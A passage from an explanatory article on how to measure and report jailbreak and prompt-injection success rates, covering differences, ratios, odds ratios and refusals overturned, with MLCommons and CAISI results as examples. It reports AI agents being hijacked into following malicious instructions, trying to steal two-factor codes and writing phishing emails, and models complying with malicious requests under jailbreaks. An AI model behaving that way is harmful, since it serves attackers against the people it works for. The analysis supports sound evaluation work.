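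| Odds ratio | [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)] | The factor by which the odds of success change | 0 upwards, with no limit | 1.84 |
| Share of refusals overturned | (a − b)/(1 − b) | Extra successes per 100 baseline refusals | 100% or less | 8.5% |
| Relative fall in safe responses | [(1 − b) − (1 − a)]/(1 − b) | Safe responses lost per 100 baseline safe responses | 100% or less | 8.5% |

Every measure except the odds ratio uses a − b. The difference is a − b itself, the relative increase divides it by the baseline successes, and the share of refusals overturned divides it by the baseline refusals. The last two rows are identical because the numerator (1 − b) − (1 − a) simplifies to a − b.

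The difference is the easiest to turn into a count. The MLCommons attacks produced seven or eight more unsafe responses per 100 requests than plain wording did. Dividing 1 by the difference gives about 13, so an attacker would need to disguise about 13 requests to get one more unsafe response than the same requests would produce in plain wording. Medical statisticians use the same calculation for harmful exposures and call the result the number needed to harm.

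The difference does not account for the starting point. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, although the first multiplies the successes by five and the second raises them by only 8%. The largest possible gain also shrinks as the baseline rises, and is 10 points at a baseline of 90%.

The relative increase is useful to someone who already knows how many unsafe responses a model gives and wants to know how much that number would grow. The ratio a/b is always 1 plus the relative increase, so an increase of 68% is the same result as a ratio of 1.68.

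The ratio is undefined when b = 0. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of DeepInception on Llama 2, for example, the success rate rose from 0% to 30%, which is a gain of 30 points but has no ratio. When b is just above zero, a small change can produce a very large ratio. An attack that raises the rate from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10, yet it adds less than one success per 100 requests.

A high baseline, by contrast, limits the ratio. The attacked rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1/b. This cap is about 9 at MLCommons' overall baseline and 2 at a baseline of 50%. A perfect attack on a model with a 50% baseline therefore has a smaller ratio than an attack that raises the rate from 1% to 3%.

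MLCommons also grades models with a ratio, but the ratio compares two models rather than two conditions. MLCommons divides each model's unsafe-response rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of 0.5 or less gets "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more gets "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%.

The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. At baseline, the eight models gave about one unsafe response for every 8.0 safe ones, or odds of 0.125. Under attack, they gave about one for every 4.4, or odds of 0.229. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, which is 1.84. Unlike the ratio of the rates, the odds ratio has no cap, because the odds grow without limit as the attacked rate approaches 100%.

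The odds ratio is close to the ratio a/b when both rates are low. People often read it as a/b, which is a serious mistake at higher rates. If an attack raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, the odds rise from 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 9, but success has become only 1.8 times as likely. The odds ratio also has no finite value when the baseline is 0% or the attacked rate is 100%.

The share of refusals overturned has a maximum of 100%, which it reaches when the attack always works, at any baseline below 100%. It is also defined at a baseline of zero, where it equals the difference, so DeepInception's share on Llama 2 is 30%. It works poorly when the baseline is close to 100%, because there are few refusals to divide by, and it is undefined at exactly 100%, where there are none. If the attack lowers the success rate, the result is negative, has no lower limit, and can't be read as a share.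 For example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives −400%.

### Counting successes or refusals

A tester can describe the MLCommons result as a rise in unsafe responses or a fall in safe ones. The difference is 7.57 points either way, with the sign reversed. The odds ratio is 1.84 for unsafe responses and its reciprocal, 0.54, for safe ones. But the relative change is a 68% rise in unsafe responses or an 8.5% fall in safe ones, because the same 7.57 points are divided by a baseline of 11.08% in the first case and 88.92% in the second.

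*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* gives an example from medical machine learning. A diagnostic model detects a disease in 75% of the patients who have it in one group and 90% in another. The ratio of the detection rates is 0.83, which is within the study's margin for treating the groups as equivalent. The same results give miss rates of 25% and 10%, and the ratio of those is 2.5, far outside the margin.

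Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, addressed this problem in "Shall we count the living or the dead?", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1958. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) sets out her argument. If a treatment lowers mortality, researchers can report the added survivors, the percentage increase in the living or the percentage decrease in the dead, and these figures often differ widely. Sheps thought there could be good reasons to prefer one of them, and that the reasons depended on whether the effect was beneficial or harmful.

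Harm happens to people who would otherwise have been fine, so Sheps divided harmful effects by the number of people who would otherwise have survived. One of her examples was smoking. If smoking never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, the relative fall in survival is the share of would-be survivors whom smoking kills. The relative rise in deaths has no such meaning, because it divides the extra deaths by the number of people who would have died anyway. For a vaccine, which is beneficial, she divided by the number of people who would otherwise have caught the disease, so the relative fall in cases is the share of those people whom the vaccine protects.

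A jailbreak is like the harmful exposure, because it can add a success only where the model would otherwise have refused. Under Sheps' rule, its gain is therefore stated as the share of refusals overturned, and a safeguard's effect as the relative fall in successes. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% when the model operated a graphical interface. That is a fall of 21.5 percentage points, or 27% in relative terms. If the safeguards never caused an attack to succeed, they stopped 27% of the cases that would otherwise have been successes.

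The formula for the share of refusals overturned is older than Sheps' paper. Abbott (1925) introduced it in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* to measure the effect of insect sprays. Some insects in any test would die without the spray, and counting those deaths would exaggerate its effect. If 20% of unsprayed insects and 60% of sprayed insects die, survival falls from 80% to 40%, so the spray killed half of the insects that would otherwise have lived. Entomologists call this a correction for control mortality.

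The correction follows from a simple model of how deaths or successes add up. If b succeed without the attack, and the attack overturns a share s of the remaining 1 − b, then:

a = b + s(1 − b)

Solving for s gives s = (a − b)/(1 − b). With the insect figures, s = (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50. Huitfeldt reports that researchers in several fields have since found equivalent formulas independently. One of them was the psychologist Patricia Cheng, who used such a formula in a 1997 theory of how people infer causes.

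The formula holds for any two rates with b below 100%, but it doesn't guarantee that s stays the same when the baseline changes. Huitfeldt describes one simple condition under which it would. If some requests have a feature that guarantees success when someone disguises them, and this feature is equally common among requests that would succeed without a disguise and requests that would not, then s is the share of requests with the feature, whatever the baseline. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, also use causal models to work out when Sheps' preferred measures would be stable between groups of patients.

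A different mechanism would keep the ratio stable. Some requests might have a feature that prevents success unless someone disguises them. If this feature were equally common on every model among the requests that succeed under attack, then b would be a fixed fraction of a. Huitfeldt considers this kind of mechanism less plausible in medicine, partly because people evolved without modern drugs, so evolution had little chance to remove traits that matter only when someone takes one. That reasoning has no obvious counterpart for language models. Sheps' argument explains what the share of refusals overturned means, but it doesn't show that an attack will overturn the same share on every model.

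### Gains by hazard

MLCommons publishes both rates for each of the 11 hazards. This table lists the hazards from the lowest baseline to the highest, with ratios and shares calculated from the published rates.

| Hazard | Plain | Under attack | Difference (points) | Ratio | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.69 | 15.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 4.89 | 14.7% |
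| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 2.84 | 10.1% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.31 | 10.3% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.31 | 12.7% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.72 | 9.4% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.61 | 10.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.14 | 2.3% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.23 | 5.0% |
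| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.16 | 3.5% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.87 | −3.3% |
| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 1.68 | 8.5% |

Which hazard the attacks affected most depends on the scale. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 11.59 percentage points for non-violent crimes and by 9.57 points for child sexual exploitation. But the rate for child sexual exploitation rose to 2.84 times its baseline, compared with 2.31 times for non-violent crimes. The share of refusals overturned was higher for non-violent crimes (12.7% against 10.1%), while the odds ratio was higher for child sexual exploitation (3.2 against 2.6).

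Violent crimes show a larger gain than child sexual exploitation on all four scales. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, a study with examples from Covid-19 deaths and bankruptcy after melanoma treatment, proves a condition under which the scales must agree. If the relative change in deaths and the relative change in survival both show a larger effect in the same group, so must the difference and the odds ratio.

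For attacks that raise the success rate, the proof takes only a few lines. Let D be the difference, R the relative increase and s the share of refusals overturned. By definition, b = D/R and 1 − b = D/s. Adding these two equations gives 1 = D/R + D/s, so:

1/D = 1/R + 1/s

A larger R and a larger s therefore always mean a larger D. The odds ratio, which equals (1 + R)/(1 − s), also grows with both. If R and s rank two hazards the same way, so does every other scale. If they disagree, as they do for non-violent crimes and child sexual exploitation, the ranking depends on the scale.

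The table also shows why a ratio measured for one hazard should not be applied to another. Multiplying the baseline for sexual content by the ratio for violent crimes gives an attacked rate of 217%, which is impossible. At that baseline, the ratio cannot exceed 4.92. Huitfeldt notes that doctors can make the same error if they follow two widely used medical guidelines, which recommend multiplying a patient's own risk by the relative risk from a trial. Adding a difference can also push a rate above 100%, but only when the baseline is high. Applying a positive share of refusals overturned, or an odds ratio, never pushes the rate above 100%.

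### Does a high baseline explain a small gain?

Maple and colleagues note that the hazards with the lowest baselines had the largest gaps. They say this is because these hazards had the most refusals for an attack to overcome, and they warn that hazards with high baselines have less room to rise.

The share of refusals overturned can be used to check how much this matters, because it divides each gain by the largest gain possible. If the attacks had overturned the same 8.5% of refusals for every hazard, violent crimes would have gained 8.4 points and sexual content 6.8, so the limit on gains would explain a gap of only 1.6 points. Violent crimes actually gained 15.11 points and sexual content lost 2.64, a gap of almost 18 points. The order of the hazards also hardly changes after the adjustment. Even for sexual content, almost 80% of the plain responses were safe, so the attacks had plenty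 of refusals left to overturn.

Something else must explain most of the pattern. The attacks may work better on requests that models usually refuse, or the way MLCommons chose the requests may have affected some hazards more than others. Judge errors could also bring the attacked rates closer together. The published rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The −3.3% for sexual content shows the limits of the fourth scale, because an attack can't overturn a negative share of refusals. Sheps' rule divides a fall in successes by the baseline successes, which gives a relative fall of 13% (2.64/20.31). Huitfeldt describes later measures that switch denominators automatically according to the direction of the effect. A table that uses one needs a note explaining this, because a 3% rise would be a share of baseline refusals and a 3% fall would be a share of baseline successes.

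### Averages of ratios

The ratio of the overall rates is 1.68, but the simple mean of the eleven ratios in the table is 2.8, even though each hazard has the same number of base requests. Someone who reported the mean might write that attacks nearly tripled the rate of unsafe responses for the average hazard.

The violent crimes category, with a ratio of 10.69, causes much of the discrepancy. The mean of the other ten ratios is 2.0. The violent crimes baseline was 3 unsafe responses out of 192, so its ratio has a very small denominator and is very imprecise.

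The ratio of the overall rates is an average of the eleven ratios, weighted by each hazard's baseline rate. Violent crimes account for 3 of the 234 unsafe responses at baseline, so their ratio gets 1.3% of the weight, compared with one eleventh, or 9.1%, in the simple mean. The weighted average is the correct one for describing how the total number of unsafe responses changed. The simple mean describes how the rate changed for a typical hazard, which a tester could have reasons to want, but it is easy to mistake for the change in the total.

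The mean of the ratios can be misleading. Suppose an attack raises the rate for one hazard from 1% to 2% and lowers it for another from 2% to 1%. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, which looks like a 25% increase. But the overall rate is 1.5% both before and after. The differences are 1 point and −1 point, and their mean is correctly zero.

Differences don't have this problem. As long as each hazard contributes the same number of requests, the mean of the eleven differences equals the difference between the overall rates. For MLCommons, both are 7.57 points. If the hazards had different numbers of requests, weighting each difference by that number would make the two equal.

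This lets readers calculate results that the benchmark doesn't state directly. Maple and colleagues report a mean gap of about 21 points for the three smaller models. If each of the eight models counts equally towards the overall mean of 7.57, the five larger ones must average (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21)/5, or about −0.5 points. So all the net gain came from the three smaller models, and the five larger ones slightly reduced it. The same calculation with ratios would also need each group's baseline.

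The share of refusals overturned lies in between. The mean of the eleven shares is 8.2%, slightly below the overall 8.5%. The two are close because the shares' denominators, the baseline safe-response rates, vary only from 80% to 98%. If the baselines varied more, the difference could be much larger.

An attack can have the same odds ratio on every group of requests but a different odds ratio overall. Suppose that an attack raises the success rate from 10% to 50% on half of the requests and from 50% to 90% on the other half. The odds ratio is 9 in each half. Overall, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4, so the overall odds ratio is not a weighted average of the odds ratios in the two halves. A tester who reports an odds ratio therefore has to say which requests it covers, even when the odds ratio is the same for every group.

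### Net and gross change

The measures so far use only the two overall rates, so they show the net change but not how many requests changed in each direction. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests, of which 30 succeed in plain wording and 65 succeed under attack. If 27 requests succeed both ways, then 38 succeed only under attack and 3 succeed only in plain wording.

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack | Total |
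|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in plain wording | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Fails in plain wording | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The attack overturned 38 of the 70 refusals, a gross share of 54%. But 3 requests that had succeeded without the attack failed with it, so the net gain is 35 requests. Dividing this by the 70 refusals gives a net share of 50%, which is the value of the formula (a − b)/(1 − b).

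The net and gross shares are equal only if the attack never turns a success into a failure. Sheps made the same assumption about smoking, and statisticians call it monotonicity. It may be reasonable for smoking, but jailbreaks often violate it. In an extreme example, Chu and colleagues found that Llama 3 complied with 39% of their plain requests but with none of the same requests inside the AIM jailbreak template.

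Without results for individual requests, a reader can only put limits on the gross share. With 30 plain successes and 65 under attack, the two groups could overlap by anywhere from 0 to 30 requests. The attack must therefore have overturned between 35 and 65 of the 70 refusals, so the gross share lies between 50% and 93%. The same reasoning puts the gross share in the MLCommons results between 8.5% and 21%. The rate for sexual content fell under attack, so some plain successes must have become failures, and the true figure must be above the lower limit.

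Some testers might prefer to attack only the requests that the model refused in plain wording, since the rest have no refusal to overturn. In the example, they would send 70 disguised requests and record 38 successes, for an ASR of 54%, which is the gross share. This figure leaves out the three lost successes, because the tester didn't attack those requests. Comparing it with another study's ordinary ASR would also make the attack look weaker than it is, since the attack's own ordinary ASR is 65%.

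Chance can make the gross share misleading even when the tester reports it correctly. If a model's answers vary between tries, some requests it refused once will succeed the next time without any attack. If each of the 100 requests had a 30% chance of success on every attempt and the attack changed nothing, the plain test would produce about 70 refusals. The attack would succeed on about 30% of those 70 requests, or 21, so a tester who looked only at refused requests would report an ASR of 30% for a useless attack. The net share would be close to zero, because about as many requests would change from success to failure as from failure to success.

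To correct for this, a tester can send the refused requests a second time in plain wording, as well as in disguise. In the imaginary case, both versions would succeed about 30% of the time, which would show that the attack had no effect. MLCommons also selected its requests by how models responded to them, but avoided the problem by measuring a new baseline for the final test.

Leaving out the requests that succeed both plainly and under attack is much less of a problem. *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* makes this point about cancer screening. Some people already have an undetected cancer when a trial begins, and a doctor may eventually diagnose it whether or not they are screened. If a large trial excludes everyone who would be diagnosed either way, the ratio of the two groups' shares without a diagnosis stays the same. The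 share of refusals overturned is 1 minus the ratio of the safe-response rate under attack to the plain safe-response rate, so leaving out requests that succeed both ways doesn't change it either.

In the example, removing the 27 requests that succeed both ways leaves 73, of which 3 succeed without the attack and 38 succeed with it. Refusals still fall from 70 to 35, so the net share is still 50%. But the difference rises from 35 points to 48, the ratio from 2.2 to 12.7, and the odds ratio from 4.3 to 25. The net share changes to the gross 54% only if the tester also removes the 3 requests that succeed without the attack but fail with it.

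Harmless requests in a test set lower the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio if a model answers them with or without the disguise, but they don't affect the share of refusals overturned. Requests that always fail leave the ratio unchanged, because they add to neither count of successes, but they lower the share of refusals overturned by adding to its denominator. In the example, removing the 32 requests that fail both ways would keep the ratio at 2.2 and raise the net share of refusals overturned from 50% to 92%.

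## Percent and percentage points in published results

Suppose a researcher reports that an attack caused "a 70% increase" in success rate from a 10% baseline. If the 70% is a relative increase, the new rate is 17%, because 70% of 10 is 7. If the researcher meant percentage points, the new rate is 80%.

The confusion arises because a success rate is already a percentage. A 70% rise in a price can only be relative, since prices are in dollars or pounds, but a percentage can rise by a share of itself or by a number of points. The two readings can also be far apart in real results. The hijacking attacks that CAISI developed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the earlier attacks. That is an increase of 70 points, or a relative increase of 636%. Calling it "a 70% increase" would lead some readers to think the new attacks succeeded 19% of the time.

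A reader who knows the baseline can check whether a reported increase could be in percentage points by adding the two numbers. If the sum is above 100%, the increase must be relative. For example, "a 70% increase" from a baseline of 40% would give 110% if it were in points, so the new rate must be 68%. If the relative reading also gives more than 100%, as with "a 30% increase" from 80%, the reported increase or the baseline is wrong.

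Adding the reported increase to the success rate on plain requests can rule out percentage points but can't confirm them, because the reading in points always gives the higher attacked rate and so reaches the 100% limit first. When the sum is 100% or less, the reader usually needs both the plain and attacked rates to tell which reading is right. In a small test, the number of requests occasionally settles the question, because successes come in whole numbers. If 20 of 200 plain requests succeed and the tester reports "a 12% increase", the relative reading would require 22.4 successes under attack. Neither 22 nor 23 successes gives an increase that rounds to 12%, so the tester must have meant points, which gives 44 successes.

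The relative and percentage-point readings of a reported increase x differ by x(1 − b), where b is the baseline. The wording therefore matters most when the baseline is low, as most developers want it to be, and makes almost no difference when the baseline is close to 100%. From a baseline of 90%, "a 5% increase" gives 94.5% if it is relative and 95% if it is in percentage points.

### Claims about defences

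Claims about safeguards have the same ambiguity. If attacks succeed 85% of the time and a new safeguard "cuts the success rate by 80%", the remaining rate is 17% if the cut is relative and 5% if it is in percentage points. Attacks would succeed more than three times as often in the first case as in the second.

When a paper reports that a safeguard cut the attack success rate, a reader can check whether the figure could be in percentage points by subtracting it from the starting rate. If the result is below zero, the figure must be relative. For example, a success rate of 50% can't fall by 80 points, so a cut of 80% must leave 10%. When both readings are possible and the starting rate is below 100%, the reading in points makes the safeguard look better, so the relative reading is more cautious for a reader who can't find the rates.

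The claim that a safeguard "blocks 80% of attacks" is ambiguous, because the 80% could be a share of all attacks or only of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a model refuses 75% of attacks without the safeguard. If 80% of all attacks fail with it, the success rate has fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the safeguard has stopped one in five of the attacks that used to work. If the safeguard instead stops 80% of the attacks that used to work, the success rate falls to 5%.

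*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports Huawei's claim that DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified model it worked on with Zhejiang University, blocks nearly all common threats. The improvement can't be calculated without the share of threats that the original model blocked on the same test.

### Two slips with the rates beside them

The executive summary of the MLCommons benchmark gives the average Resilience Gap as "7.57%", while the results section gives it as 7.57 percentage points. Percentage points are correct because Maple and colleagues define the gap as one rate minus another. The error does little harm in the summary because the same sentence gives both rates, 11.08% and 18.65%.

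Confusing percent with percentage points could do more harm if someone copied the 7.57-point gap without the attacked rate. A 7.57% relative increase on the baseline of 11.08% would give an attacked rate of 11.9%. The attacks would then seem to have added less than one unsafe response per 100 requests, when they added seven or eight. Reading points as a relative increase always shrinks the gain by a factor of 1/b, where b is the baseline rate. That factor is about nine here. The opposite mistake enlarges the gain by the same factor, so a reader who took the relative increase of 68% for points would arrive at an attacked rate of 79%.

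Maple and colleagues report a mean gap of "approximately 21%" for the three smaller models, which is easy to misread because neither underlying rate appears beside it. If those models had a baseline near the overall 11%, a reader could conclude that their attacked rate was about 13% (a 21% relative increase) or about 32% (an increase of 21 percentage points). The paper's formula for the gap shows that 32% would be right, but the summary doesn't include the formula.

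Maple and colleagues compare the new gap of 7.57 points with the 19.8% gap from version 0.5 of the benchmark. The gap's fall between versions can be stated as 12.2 points or as 62%. Neither figure is evidence that models became safer, and Maple and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

Nguyen and colleagues made a similar slip when they compared two judges' results for the translation attack. The search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), while the Qwen3 judge counted 4 (2.7%), because the two apply different criteria. The researchers call the difference "93.3%", but it is 93.3 percentage points, which is a relative fall of 97%.

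This slip would do little harm even if the paper had not given the second rate. A reader who took 93.3% as a relative fall from 96.0% would calculate a rate of 6.4% for the Qwen3 judge, less than four points too high. The two readings nearly agree because the starting rate is close to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues also give the raw counts and use "percentage points" correctly elsewhere in the paper.

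### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached a much wider audience than either of those papers. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, uses several kinds of comparison in a short list of findings.

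The most widely repeated figure concerns agent hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average "12 times more likely" than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the figure for general readers.

NIST probably used "12 times more likely" to mean 12 times as likely, as most people do. The phrase could literally mean 13 times as likely, just as "one time more" would mean twice as many. NIST used the clearer form for another finding, that DeepSeek models echoed "four times as many" misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

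NIST's announcement gave no success rates with the hijacking figure, and that omission matters more than the wording because a ratio of 12 fits very different results. If the US models followed the malicious instructions 1% of the time, the DeepSeek agents did so 12% of the time, a difference of 11 percentage points. If the US rate was 8%, the DeepSeek rate was 96%, a difference of 88 points. If the ratio compares two average rates, the US average can't have been above 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%.

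Press accounts of the full report give rates for some tests. Ticong reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. The difference is 33 percentage points and the ratio is about 9, so the ratio evidently varied between tests or between DeepSeek models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in another test, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model produced none. The difference is 48 points, and the ratio is undefined because the US model's rate is zero.

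These cases also show why "on average" needs an explanation. Dividing one average rate by another can give a very different result from averaging the ratios of separate tests, as it did for the MLCommons hazards. A test in which the US models never failed would raise the ratio of the averages and make the average of the ratios impossible to calculate.

The ratio also depends on which US models are in the comparison. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. Attempts succeeded 5.4% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 2.0% against GPT-5, 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's rate was about 11 times that of Opus 4.5, less than three times that of GPT-5, and lower than Gemini's. Contestants chose their own attacks,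 so these rates are less comparable than those from a fixed test. They still show that "12 times more likely than US frontier models" describes a particular group of models, which did not include Gemini.

NIST stated the jailbreaking result more clearly. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the US reference models complied with 8%. The difference is 86 percentage points, and DeepSeek's rate was almost 12 times as high. This ratio is similar to the hijacking ratio only by coincidence, since the two findings come from different attacks. The relative change depends on which rate is the baseline. DeepSeek's rate was 1,075% higher than the US rate, which was 91% lower than DeepSeek's.

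Ticong gives ranges for what seems to be a different count of the jailbreak results, with 95 to 100% compliance for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. Within those ranges, the difference could be 83 to 95 percentage points and the ratio 8 to 20. The ratio varies more because the US rate is small, so changing that rate by a few points can double the ratio.

Neither finding is an attack's gain as defined earlier, because both compare two models under attack. The announcement doesn't include the share of the same requests that each model answered when they were worded plainly, so it doesn't show how much the jailbreak raised that share.

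In the last of these comparisons, which concerns ability, NIST wrote that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. The scores are in a table CAISI published in December 2025 with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | Best US score | DeepSeek V3.1 | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
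| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 54.8% | 11.9 points | 22% |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 36.7% | 30.0 points | 82% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5% (GPT-5) | 40.0% | 33.5 points | 84% |

"Over 20%" is true of all three benchmarks only as a relative increase, since the difference on SWE-bench Verified is 11.9 points. Daily Security Review's account of the full report supports this reading. It describes US models as solving between 20% and 80% more problems, which roughly matches the last column but not the differences in points. NIST may instead have averaged the three differences, which would give 25 points, but that fits the press account less well.

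Even the relative reading holds only if "the best US model" can be a different model on each benchmark. GPT-5 solved 15% more tasks than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4 solved 17% more on Cybench, so neither model was over 20% ahead on all three. Readers who take the 20% as points will overestimate the lead in software engineering, and even with the correct reading they might underestimate the lead in cyber tasks, which was four times as large.

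The announcement also gives two percentages that can only be relative, because they describe quantities with no upper limit. One US model cost 35% less to use than the best DeepSeek model, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The downloads figure is easy to misread, because an increase of 1,000% multiplies a quantity by 11, not 10.

### Later evaluations from CAISI

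CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and used the most effective one for each model, task and route of attack. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, so the ratio of another model's attack success rate to GLM-5.2's would be undefined. CAISI avoided this problem by charting each model's rate with error bars.

It also charted compliance with harmful requests both with and without a public jailbreak, which provided the baseline missing from the DeepSeek announcement. GLM-5.2 complied with few of the malicious cyber requests either way.

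The same report has an ambiguous percentage in a note on mathematics tests. CAISI used a special prompt supplied by the developer, and scores were "5-10% lower" without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on the three tests. Because these scores are so high, reading the drop as percent or as percentage points changes the result by less than half a point, so the ambiguity is harmless. But both readings make the effect look small. On the first test, a fall of 5 to 10 points would raise the share of wrong answers from 1.4% to between 6.4% and 11.4%, making it roughly five to eight times as high.

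CAISI's charts of overall ability use a scale on which 400 points correspond to "a 10x increase in the odds" of solving a task. If one model solves a task half of the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it 91% of the time, which is less than twice as often. Readers who confuse odds with probability may think that the stronger model is ten times as likely to succeed.

Relative increases and relative decreases are also on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI found that the model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Where V4 Pro was 53% cheaper, GPT-5.4 mini was 113% more expensive, because the second percentage is calculated from the lower cost. That gap is much larger than the 41% gap in the other direction. Similarly, if an attack raises a 20%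 success rate by 50% and a safeguard then lowers it by 50%, the rate rises to 30% and then falls to 15%.

The July 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* avoids most of these difficulties by giving raw results. It reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2 on a test of writing software exploits, so readers can calculate that Kimi K3 was 8 percentage points, or a third, ahead. For the most serious kind of exploit, it reports that Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded on an average of 20. No ratio could express that result, and these counts also show how large the test was.

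### How readers take the two formats

Research on medical risks suggests that the choice of format affects readers even when they understand it. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, covered 35 studies of health professionals and members of the public. Some participants saw a treatment's benefit expressed as a relative reduction in risk, and others saw it as an absolute reduction, the difference in percentage points.

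Participants understood the two formats about equally well, but they judged the relative reduction to be larger and found it more persuasive. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.66 standard deviations, which means that, if responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute figure. The difference in perceived size was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations, and much less certain.

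The review also found that people understood natural frequencies, such as 8 people out of 100, better than percentages. That is a reason to report the number of successful requests along with the rate, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

These findings are about patients, doctors and treatments, and people who read AI evaluations may respond differently, especially if they work with success rates every day. But the announcement about DeepSeek was also aimed at businesses and the public, who have little reason to know what hijacking rate is normal. They are much like a patient who hears that a drug halves a risk without hearing what the risk was.

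CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials in medicine, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for outcomes that either happen or don't. An attack either succeeds or fails, so following the same rule for the MLCommons result would mean reporting both the 7.57 points and the 68%. Reporting the two underlying rates matters even more, because readers can calculate both effects from them but can't recover the rates from one effect alone.

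### What a ratio shows at low rates

Reporting only the difference in percentage points can also mislead, because it can hide real progress. In the Gray Swan results for single prompt injection attempts, the success rate fell from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. That is a drop of only 0.3 points, but it is a 60% reduction in successful attacks. An attacker would need an average of about 500 attempts per success against Opus 5, up from 200 against Opus 4.8.

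The ratio therefore better reflects an attacker's costs when attempts are cheap and the attacker can make many. The difference better reflects how often a given set of requests will cause harm. In the hijacking contest, the gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.5 was 4.9 points, while in the test with login codes, the gap between DeepSeek R1 and the US models was 33 points. The ratios were similar, at about 11 and 9. In both cases, an attacker would succeed about ten times as often per attempt against DeepSeek, but someone running a DeepSeek agent would face far more successful attacks per 100 attempts in the test with login codes.

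Low rates also make ratios sensitive to rounding. A published 0.5% could be anything from 0.45% to 0.55%, and 0.2% anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. The relative fall between the two Claude models could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 73%, and the absolute fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. A developer who wants to claim a large relative improvement at such low rates needs to publish the counts or another decimal place.

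## How judge errors and small counts distort a gain

Every success rate in a red-teaming result is a judged rate, the share of responses that a judge labelled as successes. The true rate, t, is the share that meet the tester's criteria. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes.

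A judged rate adds the real successes that the judge catches to the failures that it mislabels:

judged rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)t

Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al. both use the first form, but the second is easier to read. When no attack really succeeds (t = 0), the judged rate equals the FPR. The judged rate then rises by less than one point for each one-point increase in t, unless the judge is perfect.

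### The same errors in both conditions

Suppose that the judge has the same TPR and FPR for plain and disguised requests. When a tester subtracts the baseline from the attacked rate, the FPR cancels out:

a − b = (TPR − FPR) × (true attacked rate − true baseline rate)

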